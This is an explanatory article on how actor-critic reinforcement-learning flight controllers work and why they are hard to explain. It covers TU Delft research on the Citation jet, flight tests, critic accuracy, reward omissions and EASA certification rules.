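# Explaining neural-network actors and critics in safety-critical control

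## How an actor and a critic learn to control a machine

Actor-critic reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, using two neural networks. The actor turns the machine's measured condition and the operator's request into a command, such as an elevator angle. The critic estimates future reward, and the training algorithm uses that estimate to improve the actor. Engineers have tried such controllers on jets, drones and a satellite, at first in simulation and more recently in flight. No engineer writes the resulting control law, and it is hard to read from the networks' weights, which is a problem when a wrong command can kill people. Much of the research on explaining these controllers for aircraft comes from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. Most of that work uses the university's research aircraft, a Cessna Citation II business jet registered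 PH-LAB, usually in simulation.

### How a conventional autopilot does it

Controlling an aircraft's pitch rate is a simple example. The pitch rate, written $q$, is how fast the nose swings up or down. The pilot, or an outer layer of the autopilot, requests a pitch rate $q_R$. A sensor measures the actual $q$, and the controller compares the two and moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the aircraft. The controller repeats this every hundredth of a second. Engineers call this a closed loop because each command changes the state the controller acts on next.

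The usual conventional solution is a PID controller, short for proportional, integral, derivative. It computes the elevator angle $\delta_e$ from the error $e$:

$$\delta_e = K_P\,e + K_I\int e\,dt + K_D\,\frac{de}{dt}, \qquad e = q_R - q$$

The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term to error that has built up over time, and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing. Neumark (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, tuned such a controller for the Citation, with gains of $K_P = 1.8$, $K_I = 0$ and $K_D = 0.05$. Apart from the small derivative term, the controller moves the elevator 1.8 degrees for each degree per second that the pitch rate falls short of the requested rate, up to a limit of 5 degrees. An outer loop with three gains of its own turns an error in pitch angle into the pitch rate that the inner loop should track. An engineer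 can check this controller by hand and use linear systems theory to predict how the loop will respond and how close it is to oscillating.

But one set of gains suits only one flight condition, because the same elevator deflection has more effect at high speed than at low speed. So engineers approximate the aircraft with a linear model at many combinations of speed and altitude, and tune a set of gains for each. In flight, the computer switches or interpolates between the sets. This method, called gain scheduling, is the predominant one in passenger aircraft, according to *Online Adaptive Incremental Reinforcement Learning Flight Control for a CS-25 Class Aircraft* (Heyer, Kroezen and van Kampen, 2020). (CS-25 is the European certification standard for large aeroplanes.) The schedule is tedious to build, but it is a table in which an engineer can look up any entry.

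The table's weakness is that it covers only the conditions its designers foresaw. Ice or a damaged control surface changes the aircraft's dynamics, so the stored gains no longer suit it. Neumark's own controller tolerated little departure from ideal conditions. In an idealised simulation, its average tracking error on a sine-wave request was 4.6 percent of the request. With sensor noise, sensor delay and a realistically slow elevator, the error rose to 74.7 percent. Neumark had deliberately left the elevator's speed limit out of the tuning because allowing for it would have required an entirely different set of gains.

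More modern control methods reduce the need for a schedule. Incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion, for example, works from measured accelerations, but it still needs to know how strongly each surface acts on the aircraft, which a fault can change. The main thing reinforcement learning offers here is a controller that can cope with such a change. The stakes are considerable because loss of control in flight accounted for 60.4 percent of fatal accidents on commercial flights from 2009 to 2018, according to *Hybrid Soft Actor-Critic and Incremental Dual Heuristic Programming Reinforcement Learning* (Teirlinck and van Kampen, 2024).

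### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning restates the control problem in a few terms.

The state $s_t$ is the information the controller has about the machine at time step $t$, and the action $a_t$ is its command. *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) uses a typical full set for the Citation. The state contains three rotation rates, airspeed, angle of attack, sideslip angle, three attitude angles and altitude, and the action contains the elevator, aileron and rudder deflections. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that maps states to actions. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, $a_t = \pi(s_t)$, while a stochastic policy gives a probability distribution from which the algorithm draws an action. In tracking tasks, the policy also receives the requested value, called the reference.

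The reward $r_{t+1}$ is a single number that scores what happened after the action. The designer chooses the formula, and a careless choice can reward unwanted behavior. Neumark's task was to hold a requested pitch angle. Because pitch angle changes slowly, a controller could have earned a good reward by keeping the angle nearly right while shaking the nose violently. To prevent this, Neumark added a penalty for exceeding 10 degrees per second, among other limits.

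What the algorithm maximises is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$g_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+1+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count in the controller's objective. Neumark used 0.99 at 100 steps per second, so a reward one second away counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away counts less than 1 percent as much.

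A value function is the return to expect under a given policy. For a state alone, it is

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,g_t \mid s_t = s\,]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over everything that can happen while the controller follows $\pi$. A related function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, gives the average return if the controller first takes action $a$ in state $s$, whatever the policy would have chosen, and follows the policy from then on.

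If the pitch rate is slightly off but already converging on the requested value, $V$ is close to zero (the best possible score when every reward is a penalty). If the aircraft is diverging, $V$ is strongly negative, even though the current error may be the same.

### The actor-critic loop

Nobody knows the true value function of an aircraft, so the critic has to learn it while the actor is learning the policy. In its simplest form the loop runs like this:

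1. The actor receives the state $s_t$ and outputs a command $a_t$.
2. The aircraft, real or simulated, moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the reward function returns $r_{t+1}$.
3. The critic evaluates both states, and the algorithm computes the temporal-difference error $\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. A positive error means that the step went better than the critic had estimated.
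4. The algorithm changes the critic's weights so as to shrink this error.
5. It changes the actor's weights so that commands with a higher estimated value become more likely, and returns to step 1.

The critic's target in step 3 includes the critic's own estimate of the next state's value. Learning from its own estimates is efficient but can become unstable, so most algorithms compute the target from a second, slowly changing copy of the critic, called the target critic.

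### Training before flight, or learning during it

Most well-known actor-critic algorithms learn offline, in a simulator. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far the policy may move in one update. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains a deterministic actor against a critic that estimates $Q$. Twin-delayed DDPG (TD3) adds a second critic and uses the lower of the two estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate $Q$.

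Soft actor-critic (SAC) also takes the lower of two estimates. It maximises the reward plus a weighted entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's choices are, so that the actor keeps exploring and does not settle early on a mediocre policy. In flight, the controller uses the mean of the policy's distribution rather than a random sample.

Neumark's SAC controllers trained for 320,000 steps, less than an hour of simulated flying. Ten of them had a network layer with memory and differed only in their random starting weights. Only four of these ten met the thresholds for accuracy and smoothness. But the one selected for further tests had an error of 6.7 percent in the case where the conventional controller's error reached 74.7 percent, even though it had trained without noise, delay or a limit on elevator speed.

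When offline training ends, engineers freeze the weights and install only the actor on the aircraft. The safety argument for this arrangement is that they can test the finished policy at length before anyone boards. Its weakness is the reality gap, the difference between the simulator and the actual machine.

Online methods avoid the simulator by changing the weights while the controller is operating. They can adapt to changes in the aircraft that no designer foresaw, but the policy now flying the aircraft differs slightly from the one that flew it safely a minute ago. Teirlinck and van Kampen combined the two approaches by training a SAC policy in the simulator and adjusting it in flight with an online learner. Compared with SAC alone, the combination reduced tracking error by 5.46 percentage points in simulated failures of longitudinal control, but by less than one point in normal flight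 and in lateral failures.

### Incremental dual heuristic programming

The online learner in that hybrid was incremental dual heuristic programming (IDHP). TU Delft's explanation studies concentrate on IDHP, and its parts are small enough to follow. Heyer and colleagues applied it to a detailed simulation of the Citation, without a prior model of the aircraft or offline training.

The reward is the negative squared tracking error. For pitch rate alone, with a weight $c$,

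$$r_{t+1} = -c\,(q_{t+1} - q_R)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial r_{t+1}}{\partial q_{t+1}} = -2c\,(q_{t+1} - q_R)$$

For several tracked quantities, the square becomes a matrix product, but the idea is the same. IDHP uses the derivative on the right. If the nose is rising too slowly, the derivative is positive, so a slightly higher pitch rate would have given a better score.

The IDHP critic estimates the gradient of $V$ with respect to the state, $\lambda(s) = \partial V/\partial s$. It never computes $V$ itself, which is what an ordinary critic estimates. For each state variable, it outputs a slope that gives how much the future return would change if that variable were slightly higher. The actor needs these slopes because they give a direction for improvement, which the value alone does not.

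To connect slopes in the state to movements of the elevator, the algorithm needs some model of the aircraft, and it builds one in flight. Over a hundredth of a second even a nonlinear aircraft behaves almost linearly, so the change in state from one step to the next is approximately

$$\Delta s_{t+1} \approx F\,\Delta s_t + G\,\Delta a_t$$

$F$ describes how the aircraft's current motion affects its motion at the next step, and $G$ describes how the control surfaces change that motion. At every step, a standard procedure called recursive least squares predicts the next change in motion, compares it with the measured change, and uses the difference to correct $F$ and $G$. A forgetting factor gives older measurements less weight, so the estimates of $F$ and $G$ can adjust as the aircraft changes.

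With these pieces the critic's target follows from the chain rule:

$$\lambda(s_t) \;\leftarrow\; \left[\frac{\partial r_{t+1}}{\partial s_{t+1}} + \gamma\,\lambda'(s_{t+1})\right]\left(F + G\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s_t}\right)$$

Here $\lambda'$ is the target critic. The last bracket has two terms because a slightly different state leads to a slightly different next state in two ways, directly through the physics and indirectly because the actor would have commanded something else. The actor's weights $w_A$ then move, with a step size $\eta$, in the direction that raises the value:

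$$w_A \;\leftarrow\; w_A + \eta\left[\frac{\partial r_{t+1}}{\partial s_{t+1}} + \gamma\,\lambda(s_{t+1})\right] G\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial w_A}$$

From left to right, the factors in the product give the direction the state should have moved, the direction the elevator should have moved to cause that, and the weights to change so that the elevator moves that way next time. If the estimate of $G$ has the wrong sign, every update makes the controller worse.

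Both networks have a single hidden layer of ten neurons. The actor's output passes through a function that keeps the command within the limits of the control surface. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning* (de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen, 2023) used the same design without bias terms, so an actor with three inputs and one output would have 40 weights. Heyer and colleagues found in simulation that the controller learned to fly during a short training phase and adapted to unforeseen changes in the aircraft. They also warned that plain IDHP can fail because its learning is unstable. They addressed this with the target critic, which slows learning.

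### Where learned controllers have flown

In November 2022 and August 2023, a team from TU Delft and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) put an online learner in control of the real PH-LAB aircraft. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, list 21 trials, of which five failed. The controller started each trial with no prior information about the aircraft. It spent the first 20 to 25 seconds moving the control surfaces to identify an incremental model, then tracked a pitch rate or a roll rate, one axis at a time. In two of the failures, the estimated model parameters came out inverted, a practical example of the wrong-sign problem. After the team switched to updating the model and policy continuously, all 11 remaining trials succeeded, including one with the landing gear down and two with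 the flaps extended.

These flights support the incremental model that IDHP relies on, but they did not test its neural actor and critic. The controller was a relative of IDHP with no neural networks. It stores its value estimate as a quadratic function in a small matrix, and the team chose it partly because it had fewer and more interpretable parameters. The trials also did not include a sudden failure, because the pilots changed the configuration and trimmed the aircraft before they engaged the controller. In August 2025, Neumark still described flight tests of offline-trained networks on the Citation as a future campaign.

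Neural controllers have flown on smaller machines. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Evolving Flight Controller for Fixed-Wing Uncrewed Aircraft* covers 15 flight tests of a DDPG controller that holds speed and altitude. In *Robust Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026) found that a reinforcement-learning outer loop had smaller tracking errors than a PID outer loop on a real quadrotor flying figures of eight. The European Space Agency (ESA) worked with TU Delft on a racing drone flown by a neural network, after controllers that were perfect in simulation had crashed the real drone. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) has controlled a satellite in orbit with a network trained by reinforcement learning.

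The US Air Force Test Pilot School operates the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. In 2023, algorithms flew it in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, as part of a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) describes a flight at more than 550 miles an hour with Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall on board. In April 2026 the aircraft used its own infrared sensor to make 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live T-38 jet in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). A safety pilot is on board for every test. The school has also been testing software rules that stop an agent from crossing user-set limits, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets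 precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

The German defence company Helsing flew its agent Centaur on Saab's Gripen E fighter in Sweden in May and June 2025. According to *AI agent completes air combat test flight on Gripen E fighter* (Taylor, 2025), Centaur was trained by reinforcement learning through self-play, in which the agent improves by fighting copies of itself. Taylor writes that the agent issued fire commands, but Saab (2025) says it cued the pilot to fire. In November 2026 Saab announced that its own agents, trained in simulation, had flown the Gripen E in combat scenarios beyond visual range (Airforce Technology, *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*). The company expects operational testing or use within months, according to Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*.

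These public accounts describe tactics and give very little detail about the networks, omitting their inputs and whether they move the control surfaces directly. The more modest experiments are more useful to anyone who wants to explain a controller. *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, an earlier Delft thesis with the same title as Neumark's, reports that civil aviation made no practical use of reinforcement learning for flight control in 2024.

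*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a modest experiment in which a small aircraft learned in simulation to fly into a target. The first real flights went badly, and the developers could not tell whether the controller or the perception system was at fault until they substituted a virtual target. The controller then worked, but in three of six engagements with a stationary target, the aircraft flew through the target and turned sharply to find it again. Each training engagement had ended at interception, so the policy had never had to control the aircraft afterward.

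### What the words for explanation mean

Researchers use several overlapping terms for how well people can understand a controller. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen, following an earlier survey, define interpretability as the ability to explain something, or give its meaning, in terms a human understands. Transparency is a property of a model that is understandable by itself, as a PID law is. Explainability concerns an explanation that serves as an interface between the human and the decision maker. People must be able to follow this explanation, and it must also be an accurate proxy for the decision maker.

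The accuracy part of that definition is called faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the controller computes and does. An explanation of the interceptor's turn as evasive flying would be easy to understand but unfaithful.

Explanations also differ in how much of the policy they cover. A local explanation accounts for one command in one state, such as that turn at that moment, while a global explanation describes the policy over its whole range of operation. *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Increase Transparency of Reinforcement Learning* (van Zijl, 2022) illustrates the difference with straight lines fitted to a curve. A line can match the curve closely around one point but be far from it elsewhere.

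The last distinction is between built-in and post-hoc explanations. A built-in explanation is part of the controller's design, as when engineers give the controller a form they can read, or split the reward into named parts and learn a value for each. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen class the split reward under "transparent models", a loose use of the term, since splitting the reward doesn't make the networks that learn the values any easier to read. A post-hoc explanation is made for a controller that is already trained, and leaves it unchanged. TU Delft's flight-control studies have most often used the post-hoc method SHAP, which assigns each of the actor's inputs a share of the command. Post-hoc methods fit almost any network, including one already cleared to fly, but the explanation is separate from the controller, so someone has to check that the two agree.

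## What makes the actor and the critic opaque

A learned controller can be hard to explain for five reasons. Its computation is spread across many nonlinear units. Its commands make sense only in light of how the aircraft responds. Its training relied on a second network, the critic, whose estimates may be badly wrong. Its weights may change in flight, and its reward may omit something that matters. Shrinking the network or freezing its weights removes only some of these problems, because not all of them come from neural networks.

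### Thousands of weights, or fifty

The usual evidence for opacity is a parameter count. Van Zijl gives one for the attitude controller that Dally and van Kampen built in *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control*. The actor has nine inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and six outputs. Each neuron has one weight for every value it receives from the layer before, plus a constant called a bias, so the total is

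$$9\cdot 64 + 64\cdot 64 + 64\cdot 6 = 5056 \text{ weights}, \qquad 64+64+6 = 134 \text{ biases}$$

The actor's inputs are the errors in sideslip, pitch and roll angle, the three current surface commands and the three rotation rates. For each control surface, it outputs a mean and a spread. The spread is not used in flight, so 192 of the weights have no effect there. The weight count also leaves out some factors that normalise values inside the network. Neither correction matters much, because nobody can read 5,000 numbers as a control law.

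The number of weights is a poor measure of opacity. The same aircraft has an outer-loop actor that turns an altitude error into a requested pitch angle. By the same arithmetic, it has 1,152 weights, which is also too many to read. But its only inputs are the altitude error and the current pitch request, so an engineer can plot its output as a single surface and see every command it can give. The attitude actor has too many inputs to plot this way, and even a table of its outputs with only ten values per input would need a billion entries.

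Now take a much smaller network. Van Zijl's longitudinal IDHP actor has four inputs (pitch rate, angle of attack, pitch angle and pitch-rate error), ten hidden neurons, one output and no biases, which makes 50 weights. Before the last step, which keeps the command within the elevator's limits, it computes

$$z = \sum_{j=1}^{10} v_j \tanh(h_j), \qquad h_j = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_{ji}\,x_i$$

The function tanh is almost a straight line near zero and flattens out toward 1 and −1. The effect of a small change in pitch rate $q$ is therefore

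$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial q} = \sum_{j=1}^{10} v_j\,w_{jq}\left[1-\tanh^2(h_j)\right]$$

In a proportional controller, the corresponding number is one fixed gain. Here it is a sum of ten products, and the factor in brackets depends on all four inputs, so no single weight is "the pitch-rate gain". The individual weights don't mean much either. Swapping two hidden neurons along with their weights leaves the control law unchanged, and so does reversing the sign of every weight into and out of one neuron. With ten neurons, these changes can be combined in $10!\cdot 2^{10}$ ways, so about 3.7 billion different sets of weights give the same controller.

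If all the $h_j$ stay small, the brackets are close to 1 and the network reduces to a linear law with fixed gains. Van Zijl's actor behaved almost linearly on one simulated flight. A small network can therefore behave simply even if its form is hard to read, but showing this requires an analysis, and the result holds only for the states that analysis covered.

A linear gain matrix with 100 inputs and 50 outputs has 5,000 gains, about as many numbers as the attitude actor. Nobody can take in that many at a glance, but each gain can be read on its own. It specifies how many degrees one control surface moves per unit of one input. That meaning is the same in every state, and the contributions add up. The weights in the 50-weight network can't be read one at a time like this. Even in the matrix, a single gain isn't enough to tell whether it is too high, because that depends on the other gains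 and on the aircraft.

### The rest of the loop

One of Dally and van Kampen's simulated failures shows that a correct explanation of one output can leave much unexplained. Ten seconds into the flight, the rudder jams at −15 degrees. With its weights frozen, the controller keeps the aircraft stable but leaves lasting errors of about 15 degrees in roll and 5 degrees in pitch. The aircraft still follows its climb because the altitude actor compensates for most of the pitch error by requesting more pitch than usual.

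Suppose an investigator asks why the altitude actor requested such a steep angle. The two-input plot fully accounts for the request in terms of the altitude error and the current request. That explanation is correct, but it leaves out the rudder and the fact that the attitude actor fell 5 degrees short. Looking inside the attitude actor wouldn't help much either. One of its inputs is the rudder command, not the rudder's measured position, and it kept commanding the opposite deflection with no effect.

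The attitude actor also outputs only a change in each surface command, limited to about a hundredth of the surface's range. The elevator angle at any moment has built up from many earlier outputs, so an explanation of one output accounts for at most about a fifth of a degree.

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that issues turn advisories to uncrewed aircraft, is a harder case. Its designers computed a very large table of advisories, and an early prototype compressed the table by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks. These networks did not come from actor-critic training, but they serve the same function as an actor. Researchers have mostly verified properties of single outputs, such as whether a network commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, pointed out that such properties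 do not prove safety, because a collision also depends on how the aircraft responds and on what the system advises next.

Bak and Tran searched backward from near collisions, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation, for encounters that lead to them. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories and an intruder flying straight. The search usually found a failure within a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of a faster intruder behind it when the system turned it back into the intruder's path. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment the relative angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause. An explanation naming the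 angle as the decisive input would be right about the network, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the intruder had moved.

Random simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude produced about 17 near collisions per 1.5 million encounters, so watching the system fly would not have revealed much.

### Why sequential decisions need other explanations

Many early explanation methods dealt with classifiers, whose task ends once they have labelled an image or a loan application. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Baier, Keane and colleagues argue that these methods miss what is distinctive about a series of related decisions. Feature attribution on a policy network may show which inputs influenced an action, but not how the action contributes to the long-term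 objective or how the agent expects to handle the consequences.

Sequences of decisions are harder to explain than single decisions, partly because each choice has to account for all the future states it could lead to. A satisfying explanation may therefore have to refer to a whole trajectory or to a key event in it. The objective can also be hard to explain. Deciding and executing are separate stages, so things can happen that the system's model did not include, and the policy may change along the way.

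Baier and colleagues therefore distinguish three things to explain: the sequence of decisions and what influenced it, the algorithm, and the environment, including any mismatch between the system's model and reality. This fits the cases so far well, since the jammed rudder is a fact about the environment, and the learning algorithm was at fault when the identified model came out inverted in the Citation flight tests. A list of influential inputs would not identify the problem in either case.

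*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) similarly sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. *Causal Explanations Over Time* (2025) also counts an action's anticipated effects among the reasons for it. In its video-game example, part of the reason for running into an enemy is that the collision helps to defeat it.

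This argument matters more the further ahead the controller's objective reaches. Van Zijl's IDHP controller used a discount factor of 0.8 at 50 steps per second, so a reward a fifth of a second away counts only about 11 percent as much as an immediate one. Its long-term objective is hardly more than the next few measurements, so explaining single commands explains much of its behavior. Such explanations leave out most of what matters in collision avoidance, where an encounter can last more than two minutes.

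The phrase "how the agent expects to handle" the consequences fits a planner, which computes possible futures before it acts, better than a typical actor, which turns inputs into a command without forecasting. If an actor-critic controller contains a forecast, it is in the critic.

### The critic

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes behavior, outcomes and predictions, which earlier work often treated as one. Its example is a self-driving car that follows road signs showing the direction and distance to its destination. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, so the sign explains the behavior. But the left turn leads to a route of equal length, so the sign doesn't affect the outcome, which is the distance travelled. The distance on the sign has no effect on the car,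 but an observer can use it to predict how long the trip will be.

In an actor-critic controller, the actor determines the commands and the critic predicts the outcome. Both are opaque because it is hard to see how their weights turn an input into an output. For the actor, the weights contain everything needed to explain why a given state leads to a given command. The critic's prediction may also be wrong, and its weights alone cannot show whether it is, because the outcome depends on the actor and the aircraft.

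A critic's value estimates may well be inaccurate. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) studied PPO and a related algorithm on simulated robots. On a walking task, the critic fitted its training targets well, but its estimates were off by about 50 percent from the true value function. The agents kept improving anyway, and the critic still helped, since agents trained without one earned almost ten times less reward.

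The mathematics of training explains how a critic can be both wrong and useful. In algorithms like PPO, the critic mainly supplies a baseline. The algorithm reinforces actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate for that state. In the basic method, subtracting any fixed function of the state leaves the average update unchanged and affects only how noisy it is. In SAC and DDPG, the actor follows the slope of $Q$ with respect to the action. If the critic's estimate is

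$$\hat Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c(s)$$

then the error $c(s)$ vanishes from that slope, however large it is. What the actor needs from the critic is the right comparison between nearby commands, and a critic can get this right while its forecast of the return is far off.

A more accurate critic still helps training. In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) gave a basic algorithm more critic updates per round of training, and it then matched or beat PPO on standard simulated control tasks. Their analysis suggests that the true value often grows much faster than the critic's estimate during training, so the critic lags behind the actor. Neither study involved aircraft, so the 50 percent figure may not carry over to flight control. But anyone who presents a critic's value as the reason for a command should first compare it with the returns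 the controller actually gets.

Another problem with using the critic to explain how the actor came about is that the critic changes during training. Dally and van Kampen's attitude controller trained for a million steps, and the algorithm updated the critics at every step. The final critics are the last of about a million versions, most of which helped shape the actor.

The IDHP critic outputs only the slopes of the value function, not a forecast of the return. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (2022), a survey, describes this design as a response to the concern that ordinary critics use the flight data to update only a single scalar function. The drawback for explanation is that an output of −3 for pitch rate does not show whether the future return is excellent or terrible. In principle, adding up the slopes along a path between two states gives their difference in value. But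 training does not force the outputs to be the slopes of one consistent function, so two paths between the same states could give different answers.

### Weights that change in flight

A frozen actor always gives the same command for the same inputs, but IDHP keeps changing the actor's weights as it runs, so an explanation that was correct a minute ago may no longer hold. Van Zijl's simulated mission lasted 270 seconds, which at 50 steps per second means about 13,500 successive versions of the actor. *Lyapunov Function-guided Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (2025) describes a controller that can repeat its update within a single time step until the critic's error falls below a threshold.

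Van Zijl's attribution method required constant weights, so he looked for periods of at least four seconds in which they barely changed. These covered 77 percent of the mission for the longitudinal controller and 68 percent for the lateral one. They left out the periods when the weights changed fastest, which is when an adaptive controller most needs explaining.

Engineers wrote the learning rule, a few equations that stay the same throughout the flight. If the weights and the identified aircraft model count as the controller's memory, IDHP is a fixed algorithm with a large memory. A computer can record that memory. Storing 50 weights at four bytes each, 50 times a second, takes about 36 megabytes an hour. An investigator could then recover the exact actor that produced any command. But a regulator has to approve the aircraft in advance and can't inspect weights that don't exist yet.

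A record of the actor's weights also would not explain why they changed. Van Zijl acknowledges that analysing the actor explains only the "what" of the strategy, not the "why", and suggests studying how the aircraft model, critic and actor interact.

### What the reward leaves out

The reward is the only part of the system that anyone can read. The reward for Van Zijl's lateral controller has two terms, the squared errors in roll rate and in sideslip. The sideslip term has 100 times the weight because sideslip errors are usually much smaller. The reward has no term for how violently the control surfaces move.

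Dally and van Kampen encountered such a gap. Their reward also scored only tracking errors, and the commands were noisy when the actor set surface positions directly. They smoothed the commands by changing the actor's output to the small increments described above, without changing the reward. The smoothness therefore comes from how they connected the actor to the aircraft, and an analyst would find no sign of it in the reward or the critic's estimates. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) also seeks smooth control by limiting how much the command may change.

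Omissions can be subtler than a missing term. Dally and van Kampen capped the penalty for altitude error, so at any given moment an error of 300 metres incurs no larger a penalty than one of 240 metres. The interceptor that turned sharply after flying through its target is a related case, because its training had always ended at interception.

An omission from the reward or the training conditions isn't visible in the networks themselves. The critic estimates the reward as written, and the actor's weights reflect that estimate. Splitting the reward into named parts helps with trade-offs between them but can't reveal a part that nobody included. To find the omission, someone has to compare the reward and the training conditions with what the controller is supposed to do.

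### What simplifying the controller removes

Engineers can freeze the weights, discard the critic after training or use a small network. The table shows how each step affects the five sources of opacity.

| Source of opacity | Freezing the weights | Discarding the critic | Using a small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed nonlinear computation | Remains | Remains in the actor | Shrinks, but remains |
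| Closed loop | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Critic | No longer changes the actor | Absent in flight; its past influence remains | Easier to inspect, but can still be wrong |
| Online adaptation | Disappears | Stops, because IDHP cannot learn without a critic | Remains, but is easier to record |
| Omissions from the reward | Remain | Remain | Remain |

Freezing the controller removes the most opacity, and in simulation it hurt performance less than one might expect. Dally and van Kampen's frozen controller stayed stable in all six failures they tried. Retraining on the damaged aircraft did not always help, and with ice on the wings the retrained controller performed worse than the frozen one. But when 300 kilograms of cargo shifted to the back of the cabin, the frozen controller had a constant pitch error, and retraining removed most of it.

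A frozen controller works just as well without the critics on board the aircraft, but deleting them would remove part of the evidence of how the actor was produced.

The closed loop and the omissions remain after all three steps, and they are not unique to neural networks. Anyone could read the gains of Neumark's conventional controller, but the gains did not show that the tuning had ignored the elevator's speed limit or how badly the controller would track under realistic conditions.

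## Who needs an explanation, and whether proof or monitoring can replace it

People want explanations of a controller so they can fix it, approve it, fly with it or find out why it crashed. Each of these tasks needs a different explanation, and for some of them a mathematical proof or an independent safety monitor may work better. Regulators partly accept such substitutes, but at the end of 2026 neither Europe nor the United States had settled rules for certifying a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning.

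### One jammed rudder, four people

Dally and van Kampen's jammed rudder is a good test case. It left the simulated aircraft stable but about 15 degrees from the requested roll angle.

The designer wants to remove that error, so a useful explanation has to identify something the designer can change. One candidate is the rudder's measured position, which the actor does not receive. The designer can add it as an input, retrain the actor, and see whether the error shrinks.

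The certifier has to decide whether the controller is acceptable in every condition for which the manufacturer seeks approval, so an explanation of this one failure is of little use unless it also shows which other failures would end the same way. The manufacturer also produces most of the evidence, so the certifier needs a way to check the explanation against the controller itself.

The pilot has only seconds, and needs to know that the rudder isn't responding, that the controller can hold this bank but can't remove it, and whether taking over would help. A breakdown of the aileron command into nine inputs would only distract. Pilots' associations want "calibrated trust", which African Pilot (2026) describes as confidence that matches what a system can and can't do. An operator supervising a drone from the ground has much the same needs.

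An investigator has months to work, but only the evidence that the aircraft recorded. With the inputs and the exact weights, the investigator can rerun the flight with one thing changed, such as a rudder that moves freely, and see whether the outcome changes. The investigator is looking for a cause specific enough to help prevent a repeat on other aircraft.

In Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes operational explainability, for people such as flight crew and air traffic controllers, from development and post-operations explainability, for engineers, certifiers, maintenance staff and investigators. The first group wants to anticipate the system and understand its actions. The second wants to know in detail how inputs cause outputs, where the model's limits are and in which conditions it performs badly. The division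 works well for the amount of detail each group can use. It works less well for scope because it groups investigators, who start from one event, with certifiers, who have to cover all events.

### What regulators ask for

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results, with detail and timing that suit the recipient. Issue 2 of its guidance for applicants, published in March 2024, treats explainability as a key property of any safety-related AI system. The guidance is not legally binding.

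Issue 2 leaves out most of the controllers discussed so far. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning but excludes reinforcement learning. It also requires the model to be frozen at approval, which rules out learning in flight. Finally, EASA said it would initially accept only applications whose machine-learning parts contained no items at design assurance level A or B. Aviation engineers assign these levels to each item of software or hardware, from A for items whose failure could be catastrophic down through B, C and D. The primary flight controls of a passenger jet are normally level A. An IDHP controller on such an aircraft would therefore fail all three conditions, and a frozen SAC controller would fail two.

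EASA has begun to develop binding rules, publishing Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. The proposal gives detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to come later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA states that it does not permit online learning during operations in certified environments. Developers have to train offline and introduce each new version through a documented change process.

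Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

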